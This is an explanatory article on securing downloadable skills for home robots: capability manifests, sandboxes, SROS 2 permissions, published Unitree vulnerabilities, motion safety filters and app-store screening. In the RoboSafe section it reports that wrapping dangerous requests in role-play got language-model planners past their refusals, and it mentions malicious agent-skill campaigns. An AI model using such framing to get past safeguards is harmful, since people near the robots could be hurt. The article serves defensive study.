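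Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, worked this idea into a formal model for software-agent skills. A capability there is a pair $(r, \ell)$. The resource $r$ is one of eight types: files, network, environment variables, command line, other skills, clipboard, browser and databases. The level $\ell$ comes from a ladder:

$$\text{NONE} \sqsubseteq \text{READ} \sqsubseteq \text{WRITE} \sqsubseteq \text{ADMIN}$$

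The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "no higher than". A skill $s$ declares one level for each resource, written $Cap_D(s)(r)$. When the skill attempts an action $a$ that needs level $\ell_a$ on resource $r_a$, the sandbox allows it only if

$$\ell_a \sqsubseteq Cap_D(s)(r_a)$$

Suppose the skill "look in while away" declares WRITE for the network and NONE for everything else. Sending a picture needs WRITE on the network, so the sandbox allows it. Opening a family document needs READ on files, which is above NONE, so the sandbox refuses. The model allows no ambient authority, meaning rights that a program has only because of where it runs.

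The model also covers skills that call other skills. If a parent skill $s_p$ hands work to a child skill $s_c$, then $Cap_D(s_c)(r) \sqsubseteq Cap_D(s_p)(r)$ must hold for every resource $r$. Rights can therefore never grow along a chain of calls. If "take in deliveries" uses another developer's parcel-gripping skill, it cannot give that skill a right it lacks itself. But the rule does not stop it from passing on its right to unlock the front door, which the gripping skill does not need.

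One of the two results that Bhardwaj proves about confinement concerns SkillFortify, a working tool that examines a skill before installation. The tool infers the highest level of access the skill uses on each resource and compares it with the level the skill declares. If it finds no violation, nothing in the skill's code exceeds its declared levels. This guarantee covers only the kinds of behaviour that the tool models, and a skill that assembles a web address or a command while running may fall outside them. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms, and its overall score of 96.15% implies that it missed 20 of the malicious ones.

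The other result is that no skill can exceed its declaration, whatever its code contains, if it runs in a sandbox that checks every action as it happens. SkillFortify doesn't include such a sandbox, and Bhardwaj presents it as a design for future work. Learned policies make this kind of check more necessary on a robot than on a desktop computer.

The eight resources include no camera, microphone, motor or lock. These could be added in principle, but the four levels suit them badly. Locking and unlocking a door would both need WRITE, so to avoid repeating the SmartThings mistake, a robot maker would have to make each a separate resource. The model also treats the network as a single resource, so the "look in while away" skill would get access to all of it or none.

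### How Reachy Mini runs an app

Among the robots with a skill store, Reachy Mini has the best public description of what happens when a skill starts. According to Hugging Face, a program called the daemon runs on the robot or the attached computer. When the owner starts an app, the daemon launches it as a separate Python process and gives it a ready connection to the robot and a stop signal that the app has to keep checking. The app doesn't manage hardware connections itself, and only one app can run at a time.

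This arrangement protects the robot fairly well from honest mistakes. An app can crash without crashing the daemon, and two apps cannot send the head conflicting movements. The one-at-a-time rule also keeps a cooking assistant from listening while the baby monitor runs, provided the cooking assistant has stopped. The daemon stops an app by sending it an interrupt, which a Python program can ignore, so a host that may run hostile apps also needs a way to end them by force.

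It offers much less protection against a malicious app. Each app inherits the daemon's environment variables, which are settings a process receives when it starts. People often keep passwords for online services there, and an app gets all of them whether or not it needs any, an example of ambient authority. On the wireless model, all apps also share one Python environment, the folder that holds their software libraries. Installing one app can replace a library another app depends on, through a version conflict or on purpose. The one-at-a-time rule doesn't prevent this, because the libraries stay on the disk after an app exits.

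Hugging Face does not describe a separate account or container for each app, or any limit on the files an app can open or the addresses it can contact. An app with camera access can therefore send pictures anywhere. Apps can also offer a settings page where owners enter passwords for online services, and on the wireless model other devices in the home can open that page.

The design would be a poor choice for a 35 kg robot with arms. Hugging Face could fix much of the problem without asking app developers to change their code, by giving each app its own account and Python environment and starting it with almost no environment variables.

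### Who may send and read messages in ROS

On larger robots, a skill usually reaches the sensors and motors through ROS messages, which file permissions do not control. Programs in ROS exchange messages on named channels called topics. The camera program publishes pictures on one topic, and any program that subscribes to that topic receives them. The arm controller subscribes to another topic and carries out the commands it receives.

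ROS 1 had no built-in authentication. That was workable in a laboratory where only colleagues used the network, but it left the robots that DeMarinis et al. found on the public internet open to strangers.

ROS 2 sends its messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industrial standard with a security extension called DDS-Security. A set of tools named SROS 2 lets ROS developers use that extension. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, summarise what it provides as authentication by certificate, access control and encryption. Setting it up on a robot goes roughly like this:

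1. The robot maker creates a certificate authority, a master key whose signature all programs on the robot accept.
2. For each program, the maker creates an enclave, which is a folder holding a private key, a signed certificate and a signed list of permissions.
3. The permissions come from a policy file that lists the topics the program may publish or read.
4. When the program starts, it presents its certificate, and the other programs check the signature before exchanging anything with it.
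5. The middleware compares each topic the program tries to use with the signed permissions, and encrypts the messages.

A policy for "look in while away" could look like this, with invented topic names:

```xml
<policy version="0.2.0">
  <enclaves>
    <enclave path="/skills/look_in_while_away">
      <profiles>
        <profile ns="/skills" node="look_in_while_away">
          <topics subscribe="ALLOW">
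            <topic>/camera/hallway_low_res</topic>
          </topics>
          <topics publish="ALLOW">
            <topic>/host/video_to_owner</topic>
          </topics>
        </profile>
      </profiles>
    </enclave>
  </enclaves>
</policy>
```

A working file would also need a few standard entries that every ROS 2 program uses. This example lets the skill read a low-resolution picture of the hallway and pass its video to a host program, which sends it to the owner's phone, so the skill needs no internet access of its own. The file lists no topic for the arms or the door lock, so the middleware blocks the skill from accessing either.

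SROS 2's rules can allow or block arm commands from a "clear the table" skill, but they can't limit how fast the arm moves, which takes a separate check on each command. The rules cover only ROS messages, so a skill with an open internet connection can bypass them. The keys are stored as files on the robot's disk, so two skills that share an account can read each other's. SROS 2 therefore depends on each skill having its own account.

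Shen and colleagues point out that SROS 2 also protects a message only once it has entered the protected channel, and doesn't establish whether its content is true. They showed on a real robot arm with SROS 2 switched on that malicious code running alongside the robot's own application could falsify messages before they were encrypted, so the false messages arrived with valid signatures. The ROS 2 developers acknowledged the problem and discussed it at a committee meeting. For a skill store, the lesson is to keep downloaded code out of the accounts and processes that run the host's own ROS programs.

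Researchers have also found faults in SROS 2 itself. Deng and colleagues showed in 2022 that weaknesses in its architecture could give a program permissions nobody had granted it. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) still lists those weaknesses among the fundamental limitations of SROS 2, so a robot maker shouldn't assume later releases have removed them.

Many robots probably don't use these protections, because ROS 2 leaves them off by default. Even when a developer turns them on, a program without keys can start unprotected unless the developer also chooses the strict setting. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many robots run with SROS 2 enabled. Several software versions of Unitree's Go2 robot dog lacked an equivalent protection, according to *CVE-2026-27509 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. They didn't authenticate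 programs on an internal DDS topic that accepts new code, so someone on the same network could place a program on the robot that later ran as root.

### What a skill brings into its container

Developers who build skills on ROS usually start with a ready-made container image and add code from public repositories. Shen and colleagues collected usage statistics for 4,429 ROS-related images on the container registry Docker and 5,322 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub.

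| | Official or verified | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Container downloads, of 74.7 million | 89.8% | 10.2%, or 7.6 million, spread over about 4,400 images |
| Code repositories, of 5,322 | 76 | 5,246 |

The repositories belong to 3,636 owners, and more than 2,000 have fewer than five stars, GitHub's measure of approval. Shen and colleagues caution that these figures do not imply that third-party software is malicious. The number of downloads also isn't the number of robots using the software, since automatic build systems can fetch the same image many times a day. The counts do show that a great deal of ROS software comes from people whom few others have checked.

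A container limits what a component of a skill can do to the rest of the robot, but the component still has every permission the skill has. If a "clear the table" skill includes a faulty or hostile gripping library, that library can move the arms, because the skill can.

### When strangers can take over the host

All of these protections rely on the host, which creates the accounts, starts the containers, sets the network rules and stores the SROS 2 keys. Someone who gains root on the host can change all of them and so remove the limits on any skill. Bhardwaj's threat model assumes that an attacker cannot break a correctly built sandbox. Recent work on consumer robots suggests that this assumption is not yet reasonable for them.

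The Go2 is again the nearest case to a skill store. Its owners can write small programs in Unitree's phone app and share them through the app's community marketplace. NVD's *CVE-2026-27510 Detail* reports that some versions of the robot ran these programs as root without checking their integrity or content. A malicious program from the marketplace could therefore take over an affected robot if its owner imported and ran it. VulnCheck, the security company that filed the entry in February 2026, scored the flaw 6.4 out of 10, which seems low because marketplace users are expected to import and run other people's programs.

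A host can also undermine a skill's limits even when no one attacks it. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart Unitree's G1 and examined its software and network traffic. The robot had more protection than many, with two layers of encryption around its configuration and a structured system for managing its internal services. But the encryption relied on fixed keys, so the researcher could decrypt the configuration away from the robot. The G1 also stayed connected to outside servers and sent them audio, visual, spatial and motor data without the owner's explicit consent. A manifest rule that pictures stay on the robot binds only the skill, so such a robot could still send the family's pictures out of the house. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security.

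In spring 2025 researchers publicised a backdoor in an earlier Unitree model, and the company replied that newer models, including its humanoids, had a more secure version, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). In September researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a different flaw that did affect those newer models, in the Bluetooth function that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected, and reports that an attacker within Bluetooth range could gain root access. A hijacked robot could then pass the attack on to others nearby.

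Makris and Finisterre had first written to Unitree in May 2025. According to the timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), published by the group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), the company told them in July that a fix might take years, then stopped answering. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates still didn't address the flaw.

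Unitree handled the next large disclosure better. Olivier Laflamme spent about three months examining the G1 and reported two ways of gaining root, one of them over Bluetooth. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how Unitree's cloud service would release a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Unitree corrected this within about two months, paid Laflamme $5,000 and, by his account, cooperated well. Faults in the robot's own software take longer to fix. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) found no confirmed fixed version when Laflamme published on 27 August. Laflamme tested the attack's spread between robots on only two machines in one room, so nobody knows how far it would travel in a warehouse.

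These dates overlap with the full opening of Unitree's store for the G1 in May 2026, the month Laflamme found the cloud flaw. There is no sign that anyone used a store skill to exploit these flaws. But during those months, G1 owners could not have known from a careful review of each skill that the robot would hold the skill to its limits. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) records a further critical flaw in the Go2, published on 24 October, with a score of 9.4 and no known exploitation.

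Unitree appears so often partly because researchers can afford its robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton for walking and a window cleaner, each from a different maker, and found 38 flaws, 30 of which they rated critical or high. An AI security tool guided by human operators did most of the work in about seven hours. The team estimates that experts would have needed 33. All the mowers in the range shared one set of credentials, and the researchers could see 267 connected machines. Three robots can't represent the market, the team includes employees of Alias Robotics, and it rated the severity of the flaws itself.

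The researchers tried to contact all three makers. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". A company with that policy will learn of flaws in its host system when everyone else does, and AI tools are making such flaws easier to find.

Owners can do a little to protect themselves. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to put the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off its Bluetooth. A guest network would still let the "look in while away" skill reach the owner's phone over the internet, while blocking a hijacked robot's access to the family's laptops.

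Makers can refuse to run any downloaded skill as root. They can also put the software that limits movement on a separate computer, so that someone who takes over the main one can't switch the limits off. Laflamme warned that an intruder on the G1 could disable its collision detection. The G1 has a separate computer for walking, but SC Media reports that the Bluetooth attack gave root access to that computer. A second computer helps only if it accepts no wireless connections and no new code from the main one.

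## Checking each movement before it reaches the motors

Even if the sandbox works and "clear the table" never exceeds its manifest, the skill can still knock over a child in its way, because the manifest has to let it use the arms in the dining room. A manifest can set a general speed limit, but nobody can specify in advance where everyone in the house will be standing.

*Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) describes a video from China in which a humanoid accidentally kicked a child during a martial-arts show. The incident ended well. No sandbox would have blocked the kick, because a martial-arts skill needs permission to kick. Unitree's store offers similar routines.

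A safety filter is a check between the skill and the motors that stops or alters any command that breaks a stated limit. The host has to run the filter because a malicious developer would leave such checks out of a skill, and few developers know the weight and braking distance of every robot a store serves. The host must also deny skills direct access to the motors, for example with ROS 2's access rules, or a skill could bypass the filter.

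### Fixed limits

The simplest filter compares each command with a list of fixed numbers. PhyAgentOS, a software layer between language-model planners and robots, contains one called SafetyGuard. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhyAgentOS*, describe it as one of five protections:

1. Before a job starts, the system checks that the skill and the robot fit together and that the job uses only permitted operations.
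2. Converters translate each command into the robot's own units and coordinates.
3. SafetyGuard examines the result. It looks for malformed numbers, compares the command with limits on joint angles, workspace, speed, acceleration and duration, and checks the emergency stop. It can reject a command, halt the robot or, where the settings allow, trim the command to the limit.
4. A monitor expects regular signals from each program and ends the job if they stop.
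5. The robot's built-in limits, such as collision detection and the hardware emergency stop, apply last, even if everything above them has failed.

SafetyGuard records a code for each intervention, so an investigator can later tell a blocked command from a skill that failed by itself. PhyAgentOS also stores lessons from earlier jobs, but this learning process cannot change the safety limits. Liu and colleagues describe tests on real robots, including commands that deliberately exceed the limits. The design is sensible, but they give no interception counts or stopping times, so it is not yet known how well it works.

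Force is harder to limit than speed. Torque is the turning force of a joint, and dividing it by the distance from the joint gives the push at that distance. The *Unitree G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, a German distributor, gives the standard G1 a maximum knee torque of 90 newton-metres. If the lower leg is 30 cm long, the foot can push with about 300 newtons (90 ÷ 0.3), roughly the weight of a 30 kg object. A host can keep arm torque well below its maximum during housework, but the robot needs strong knees to stand up, so the host has to prevent kicks some other way.

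Fixed numbers also take no account of who is nearby.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, a way to run new control software on machines that must not fail. It uses two controllers. One is capable but, like a learned policy, cannot be fully verified. The other is simple enough to test thoroughly, though it may do little more than bring the machine to a safe state. A small program monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state that controller can't recover from.

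The hard part is switching to the backup controller early enough. Suppose a robot walks at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and can slow by at most 1 m/s each second without falling. It travels 0.2 m before it starts to brake and another 0.5 m while braking. To stop 0.5 m from a person, it must switch when the person is 1.2 m away. If it waits until 1 m, even a perfect backup controller will stop it only 0.3 m away.

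For "clear the table", the backup could stop the robot and set the plate on the nearest clear surface, as line 10 of the manifest requires. But a filter that switches to the backup cautiously can prevent a skill from doing much of its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) tested filters on a robot whose learned policy always lifted a bag and spilled it. A switching filter barely let the robot lift the bag or move it along the table.

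### Slowing down as the margin shrinks

A control barrier function limits a robot gradually instead of switching. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state $x$ that measures the safety margin. It is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a robot that must stay at least 0.5 m from people, with $d$ as the distance in metres to the nearest person, the margin is

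$$h(x) = d - 0.5$$

The filter passes only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The margin may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly. If the robot moves straight towards someone who is standing still, $d$ falls at the robot's speed $v$, so $dh/dt = -v$ and the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - 0.5)$$

With $\alpha$ = 1 per second, a 35 kg robot gets these limits:

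| Distance to the person | Margin $h$ | Fastest approach | Energy at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 70 J |
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 39 J |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 17.5 J |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 4.4 J |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that starts 2 m away and always moves at the limit is 1.05 m away after one second and 0.57 m away after three. In theory it never gets as close as half a metre.

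The condition also depends on the person's speed. If someone 1 m away walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the robot must back away at 0.5 m/s. A filter that treats people as stationary would let it keep walking forward at 0.5 m/s.

A larger $\alpha$ lets the robot approach faster and brake later. A robot that follows the limit exactly must brake at $\alpha v$, so at 2 m/s it needs 2 m/s² with $\alpha$ = 1 and 4 m/s² with $\alpha$ = 2. A two-legged robot might fall over if it braked that hard, so the maker has to choose $\alpha$ for each machine.

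The filter changes each command as little as possible. If the skill proposes the command $a$, the filter finds the command $\tilde a$ that meets the condition and minimises $\lVert \tilde a - a \rVert^2$. A movement away from the person passes unchanged.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested such a filter on a real robot arm. Two vision-language-action models, learned policies that work from camera images and a written instruction, had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer with an obstacle in the way. Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in every run. With the filter it never did, but it finished the task in only 5% of runs with one model and 40% with the other. The filter's corrections had pushed the arm into positions the training demonstrations did not cover.

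The researchers then trained the models on demonstrations that reached the goal by several routes. With the filter on, the arm finished safely in 65% to 90% of runs. The filter was still needed after this training. In a test of one retrained model on one task, the arm without the filter collided in 20% to 35% of runs with familiar obstacles and in 50% to 65% of runs with unfamiliar ones.

A skill trained without the host's filter may work on the developer's own robot but fail on customers' robots. A store could avoid this by publishing the filter and asking developers to test their skills with it.

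Moving obstacles are harder to avoid. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm instead of the hand alone, and tracked the obstacle with a camera. In simulation, it cut the share of runs with a collision from 66% to 27%. On a real arm, runs with a collision fell from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16. The filter's calculation almost always took no more than 2.2 milliseconds on a laptop processor, so computing time is no reason to leave a filter out. But the simulated obstacles moved at no more than 5 cm per second, much slower than a toddler.

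### How hard a robot may touch someone

Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, a 35 kg robot carries 17.5 J at 1 m/s (½ × 35 × 1²) and 70 J at 2 m/s, the G1's top speed. A fall releases about 200 J, nearly three times the energy at top speed, so a speed limit alone does not deal with the largest danger.

The harm depends on how abruptly the robot stops. If a robot walking at 1 m/s pins someone against a wall and stops within 3 cm, the average force is about 580 newtons (17.5 joules ÷ 0.03 metres). ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people, set a limit of 140 newtons for a steady push on the chest and 280 newtons for a brief impact. At 0.5 m/s the average force would be about 146 newtons, though the peak would be higher. These limits are for adults at work, and a home with a toddler needs lower ones.

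Four sets of standards bear on such a robot, and only some apply in a home.

| Document | What it covers | Status | Applies in a home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Revised in 2025 | No |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in personal and commercial use | 2014 edition; final draft of a replacement in approval in June 2026 | Yes |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Committee draft in June 2026 | No |
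| GB/T 48317 | Humanoid robots, including how they perceive their surroundings | Part 2 approved in China in 2026 | Depends on the part |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 was the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). The Robot Report adds that the new edition incorporated ISO/TS 15066, which had been a separate document.

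The older safety standards did not fit balancing robots. According to the proposal that led to ISO 25785-1, hosted on the website of the UK's Manufacturing Technologies Association, ISO 10218 did not address the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482 did not cover factories. The draft of ISO 25785-1 fills this gap for workplaces closed to the public but excludes household robots, so a family with a two-legged robot has to look to ISO 13482. According to ISO's summary, the draft replacement for ISO 13482 bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots. Neither draft's summary mentions third-party skills that owners add after the sale.

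Rules specific to humanoids are only starting to appear. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an automatic summary of a trade magazine's guide, reported in September that none of five planned ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots had been published. In China, which has moved faster, the market regulator recently approved six national humanoid standards, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026), and a draft government plan calls for at least 100 by 2028. These figures don't show whether the standards are legally binding.

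### Checks for robots that plan in words

Limits on speed and distance would not stop a robot from gently putting a metal fork in a microwave and switching it on. *RoboSafe* (2025) presents a check for dangers of this kind in robots that use a language model to plan. Before each step, a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, goes through two routines:

- **Looking at the scene.** The model lists the visible objects and their properties, retrieves similar cases from a memory and writes a short test in Python, such as whether the robot is holding a knife. If the test finds a danger, the system blocks the step.
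- **Looking back at earlier steps.** When the job starts, the model turns the instruction into rules about order, such as switching the stove off within two steps of switching it on. If the robot is about to break a rule, the system inserts the missing step.

The researchers tested RoboSafe in a simulated home on three planning systems, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and compared it with four existing guards. ThinkSafe has a model judge whether each action is harmful. Poex adds safety rules to the planner's instructions. AgentSpec uses rules written by hand, and GuardAgent was developed for software agents. The figures below are averages over the three planning systems.

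| Guard | Dangerous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed | Long tasks planned safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% | 10% |
| ThinkSafe | 8% | 24% | 6% |
| Poex | 75% | 39% | 9% |
| AgentSpec | 66% | 91% | 9% |
| GuardAgent | 54% | 54% | 9% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% | 37% |

ThinkSafe stopped almost as many dangerous tasks as RoboSafe, but it also blocked so many harmless steps that the robot finished only a quarter of its ordinary work. With RoboSafe, the robot finished about seven percentage points less of that work than it did without a guard. RoboSafe did less well on long tasks, almost two thirds of which still had no safe plan. When the researchers wrapped dangerous requests in role-play, which often gets past a model's own refusals, planners carried out 87% of them without a guard and 5% with RoboSafe.

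RoboSafe's starting examples came from a separate part of the same benchmark as the test tasks, so a real kitchen may have dangers that its memory doesn't cover. The real-world evidence is two demonstrations on a small arm, one with a knife and one with a wooden block above a figure lying down. In both, the arm stopped after it had picked up the object. The reported delay is 0.02 seconds per action, which seems too short to include the second model's reasoning.

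RoboSafe checks the meaning of a step, and SafetyGuard checks the numbers in a command. Neither would catch a forearm that sweeps a glass off the table during a step called "put the plate in the sink". A barrier filter that covers the forearm could catch this if someone had set it to avoid the glass.

### Where filters fail

A filter depends on what the robot's sensors detect. If the cameras overestimate the distance to a child by 30 cm, the barrier above allows 0.8 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s when the child is 1 m away, and the robot stops 20 cm from the child instead of 50 cm. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) notes that reflections and dust already disrupt perception in factories. Kitchens add steam and glass doors. A maker who knows the worst likely error can add it to the minimum distance. The host should also use its own sensor readings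 and never a skill's description of the room, because a malicious skill could report that the room is empty.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that measurements are exact and that some command can still keep the robot safe. Agarwal says that a working system meets these assumptions only partly. When no command satisfied all the conditions, the experimental system sent the policy's original command to the arm. In that situation, a home robot should switch to a tested backup controller, as in Simplex.

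Filters also enforce only the rules that someone has given them. A filter that checks only speed, force and distance from people could allow a skill to tip a full glass over a laptop. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions to enforce rules based on what objects are as well as how far apart they are, such as keeping a cup of water away from the space above a laptop. Nakamura and colleagues trained a barrier for spills, which are hard to describe with a formula. In both cases, a person still had to think of the harm first.

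Stopping a two-legged robot can be dangerous because it needs power to stay upright. MYBOTSHOP's manual says that the G1's emergency stop puts the robot into a damping mode, in which it will "slowly fall to the ground". This is better than a sudden collapse, but the robot could still hurt a child beside it or spill the soup it is carrying on someone nearby.

In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. If kneeling lowers a 35 kg robot's centre of mass from 60 cm to 30 cm, a later fall releases about 100 J instead of 200 J. But kneeling takes time and space, so the host has to start it while the person is still some distance away. The host also has to determine what to do with anything the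 robot is carrying, such as soup.

Strict limits also make a robot less useful. A robot that must stay half a metre from everyone can't hand over a glass of water or help someone out of a chair. If it keeps freezing in a busy kitchen, the family will look for a way to switch the filter off. A better design would replace the distance rule with low limits on the hand's speed and force, but only during a handover. A skill could request that exception in its manifest, but the host should decide when it applies. Even then, two sensible filters can require opposite movements.

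## Screening the developer and the package

Sandboxes and safety filters limit what a bad skill can do on the robot. A store can also refuse to distribute the skill. Suppose an unknown developer submits a skill called "take in deliveries". Before trying it on a robot, a reviewer can find out who the developer is, check the skill's name and description, list the outside software it includes, scan its code and written instructions, and compare what it declares with what it contains. Phone app stores have screened apps in similar ways for over a decade, on a far larger scale than any robot store.

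### What phone stores catch and miss

In the early years of Google's Android store, developers could publish apps without prior review. In February 2012 Google disclosed Bouncer, a service that scanned apps for known malware and ran each one on a simulated phone to look for hidden behaviour. Google credited it with a 40% fall in potentially malicious downloads between the first and second halves of 2011. A few months later the researchers Jon Oberheide and Charlie Miller showed that an app could tell Bouncer's simulated phone from a real one. In 2015 Google announced that it had also begun using human reviewers to check apps before publication.

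The latest official totals, for 2025, come from Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) and a Google post on the safety of its app store.

| 2025 | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Apps kept out | Over 2 million of 9.1 million submissions | Over 1.75 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,000 | Over 80,000 |
| Privacy | Over 443,000 submissions cited for violations | Over 255,000 apps denied excessive access to sensitive data |

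Apple rejected about 22% of the app submissions it received, mostly for reasons other than malware. Over 371,000 submissions copied other apps, were spam or misled users in some other way. Hidden or undocumented features, the category closest to a malicious robot skill, led to over 22,000 rejections, about one submission in 400.

The totals show how much the stores stopped but not how much they let through. heise online's *Google*, a German news article, compares Google's 1.75 million with 2.36 million in 2024 and 2.28 million in 2023. Google attributes the fall to better prevention, but the total would also fall if its review had become worse at spotting bad apps.

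Outsiders find some of the harmful apps that app store review misses. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, reported in April that a new version of the SparkCat malware was in two apps on the App Store and one on Google Play, a year after Apple and Google had removed the original. It searched people's photos for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. McAfee's *Uncovering a Large-Scale Fake Apps Adware Campaign on Google Play* (2026) connects more than 1,900 advertising-fraud and nuisance apps to one campaign. Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026) describes a network of over 400 apps and websites. Some of the apps looked like harmless tools in both stores but revealed a deepfake generator after installation.

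The case most like a household robot skill is UltraMob, spyware that an Italian surveillance company sold to governments. *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that it stayed in the store for six months. The app, MySupport, offered to help people diagnose poor phone reception and call quality. Tsai (2026), in *UltraMob Government Malware in the App Store*, notes that most of the spying relied on permissions that users had granted under false pretences, although the app reached WhatsApp data through a flaw in the phone's sandbox. A call-quality app has an obvious reason to ask for the microphone, and "Look in while away" has an equally good reason to ask for the camera and the network, so a reviewer can't rely on implausible permission requests to identify spyware.

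Tsai also quotes the writer Nick Heer, who observed that outsiders cannot judge how unusual such an event is because of how Apple runs its store.

### Knowing who the developer is

If a store knows who a developer is, it can ban the person as well as the account, and an injured owner has someone to sue. Banning only the account is a weak deterrent if the developer can replace it for free. Apple let in over 306,000 new developers in 2025, rejected more than 138,000 enrolments and closed about six accounts for every ten developers it let in.

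Google is extending developer identity checks to Android apps distributed outside its own store. Since 30 September 2026, certified Android phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have blocked ordinary installation of apps from unregistered developers, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026). Certified phones ship with Google's services and, according to F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the worldwide rollout starts in January 2027.

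The Russian technology site OpenNET lists the requirements for verifying Android developers in *C января 2027 года начнётся повсеместное внедрение обязательной верификации разработчиков Android-приложений* (2026). A developer who isn't already on Google Play pays $25 and supplies a name, home address, email address, phone number and photo of an identity document. An organisation also confirms its website and gives an international company number. The developer then registers each app's name and proves ownership with its signing key, the secret code that marks the app as the developer's. Google's *Android developer verification* describes an account that lets students and hobbyists share apps with up to 20 devices without paying or showing identification. Experienced users can also install unregistered apps through a longer procedure, with checkpoints meant to help people being pressured by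 a scammer.

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the scheme, objects that people bought their phones believing they could run whatever software they chose. Its claim that developers will no longer be able to share an app with friends and family without Google's approval goes too far, given the two exceptions. But the underlying complaint is sound, because one company, which runs the largest Android store, will hold a register of nearly everyone who writes Android apps and can remove people from it. Someone who writes an app for dissidents has good reason not to give Google a home address.

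Google argues that requiring a real, accountable identity stops people from using anonymity to cause harm repeatedly. It says its scanner found over 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025. That supports some control over outside sources, though this is a count of apps, not victims. The UltraMob spyware is evidence both for and against verification. TechSpot's *Spyware disguised as a network utility app sat on Apple's App Store* (2026) reports that its Android version spread through phishing websites, the route that verification should make harder. The iPhone version came through Apple's store, even though developers have to enrol there, and a company that sells spyware to governments can produce a business registration.

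One security advantage of open distribution is that researchers can download and examine an entire registry, as they have done repeatedly with registries of software-agent skills. Nobody outside Apple can do this with the App Store.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 agent skills and compared how registries distribute them. ClawHub reviews uploads and stores its own copies, while Skills.sh lists skills that remain in their developers' GitHub repositories. A stranger could have taken over seven abandoned repositories and gained control of 121 listed skills, including one with over 1,000 installations. A robot store can avoid this by keeping its own copy of every skill it lists. Even with reviews and its own copies, ClawHub later suffered the largest known campaign of malicious skills.

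A robot store could match its identity checks to the risk each skill poses. It could let an anonymous hobbyist publish a dance to 20 robots, much as Google's student accounts allow, but require a verified identity before listing any skill that unlocks a door or streams video. The risk to bystanders, such as a courier or a visiting grandchild, justifies stricter checks than a phone store would apply to a puzzle game.

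Verifying developers doesn't help if an attacker takes over an honest developer's account, but signing keys do. If a skill such as "take in deliveries" must carry its developer's signature, and the developer keeps the key offline, an attacker can't publish a fake version with only a stolen password.

### Names that sound or look alike

A reviewer should next check whether the submission could be mistaken for something else. Gangwar mentions a fake Chrome browser that appeared on Google Play in October 2026. An owner looking at a screen can notice a misspelling or an unfamiliar publisher, but a family that asks a robot aloud to take in the deliveries sees neither.

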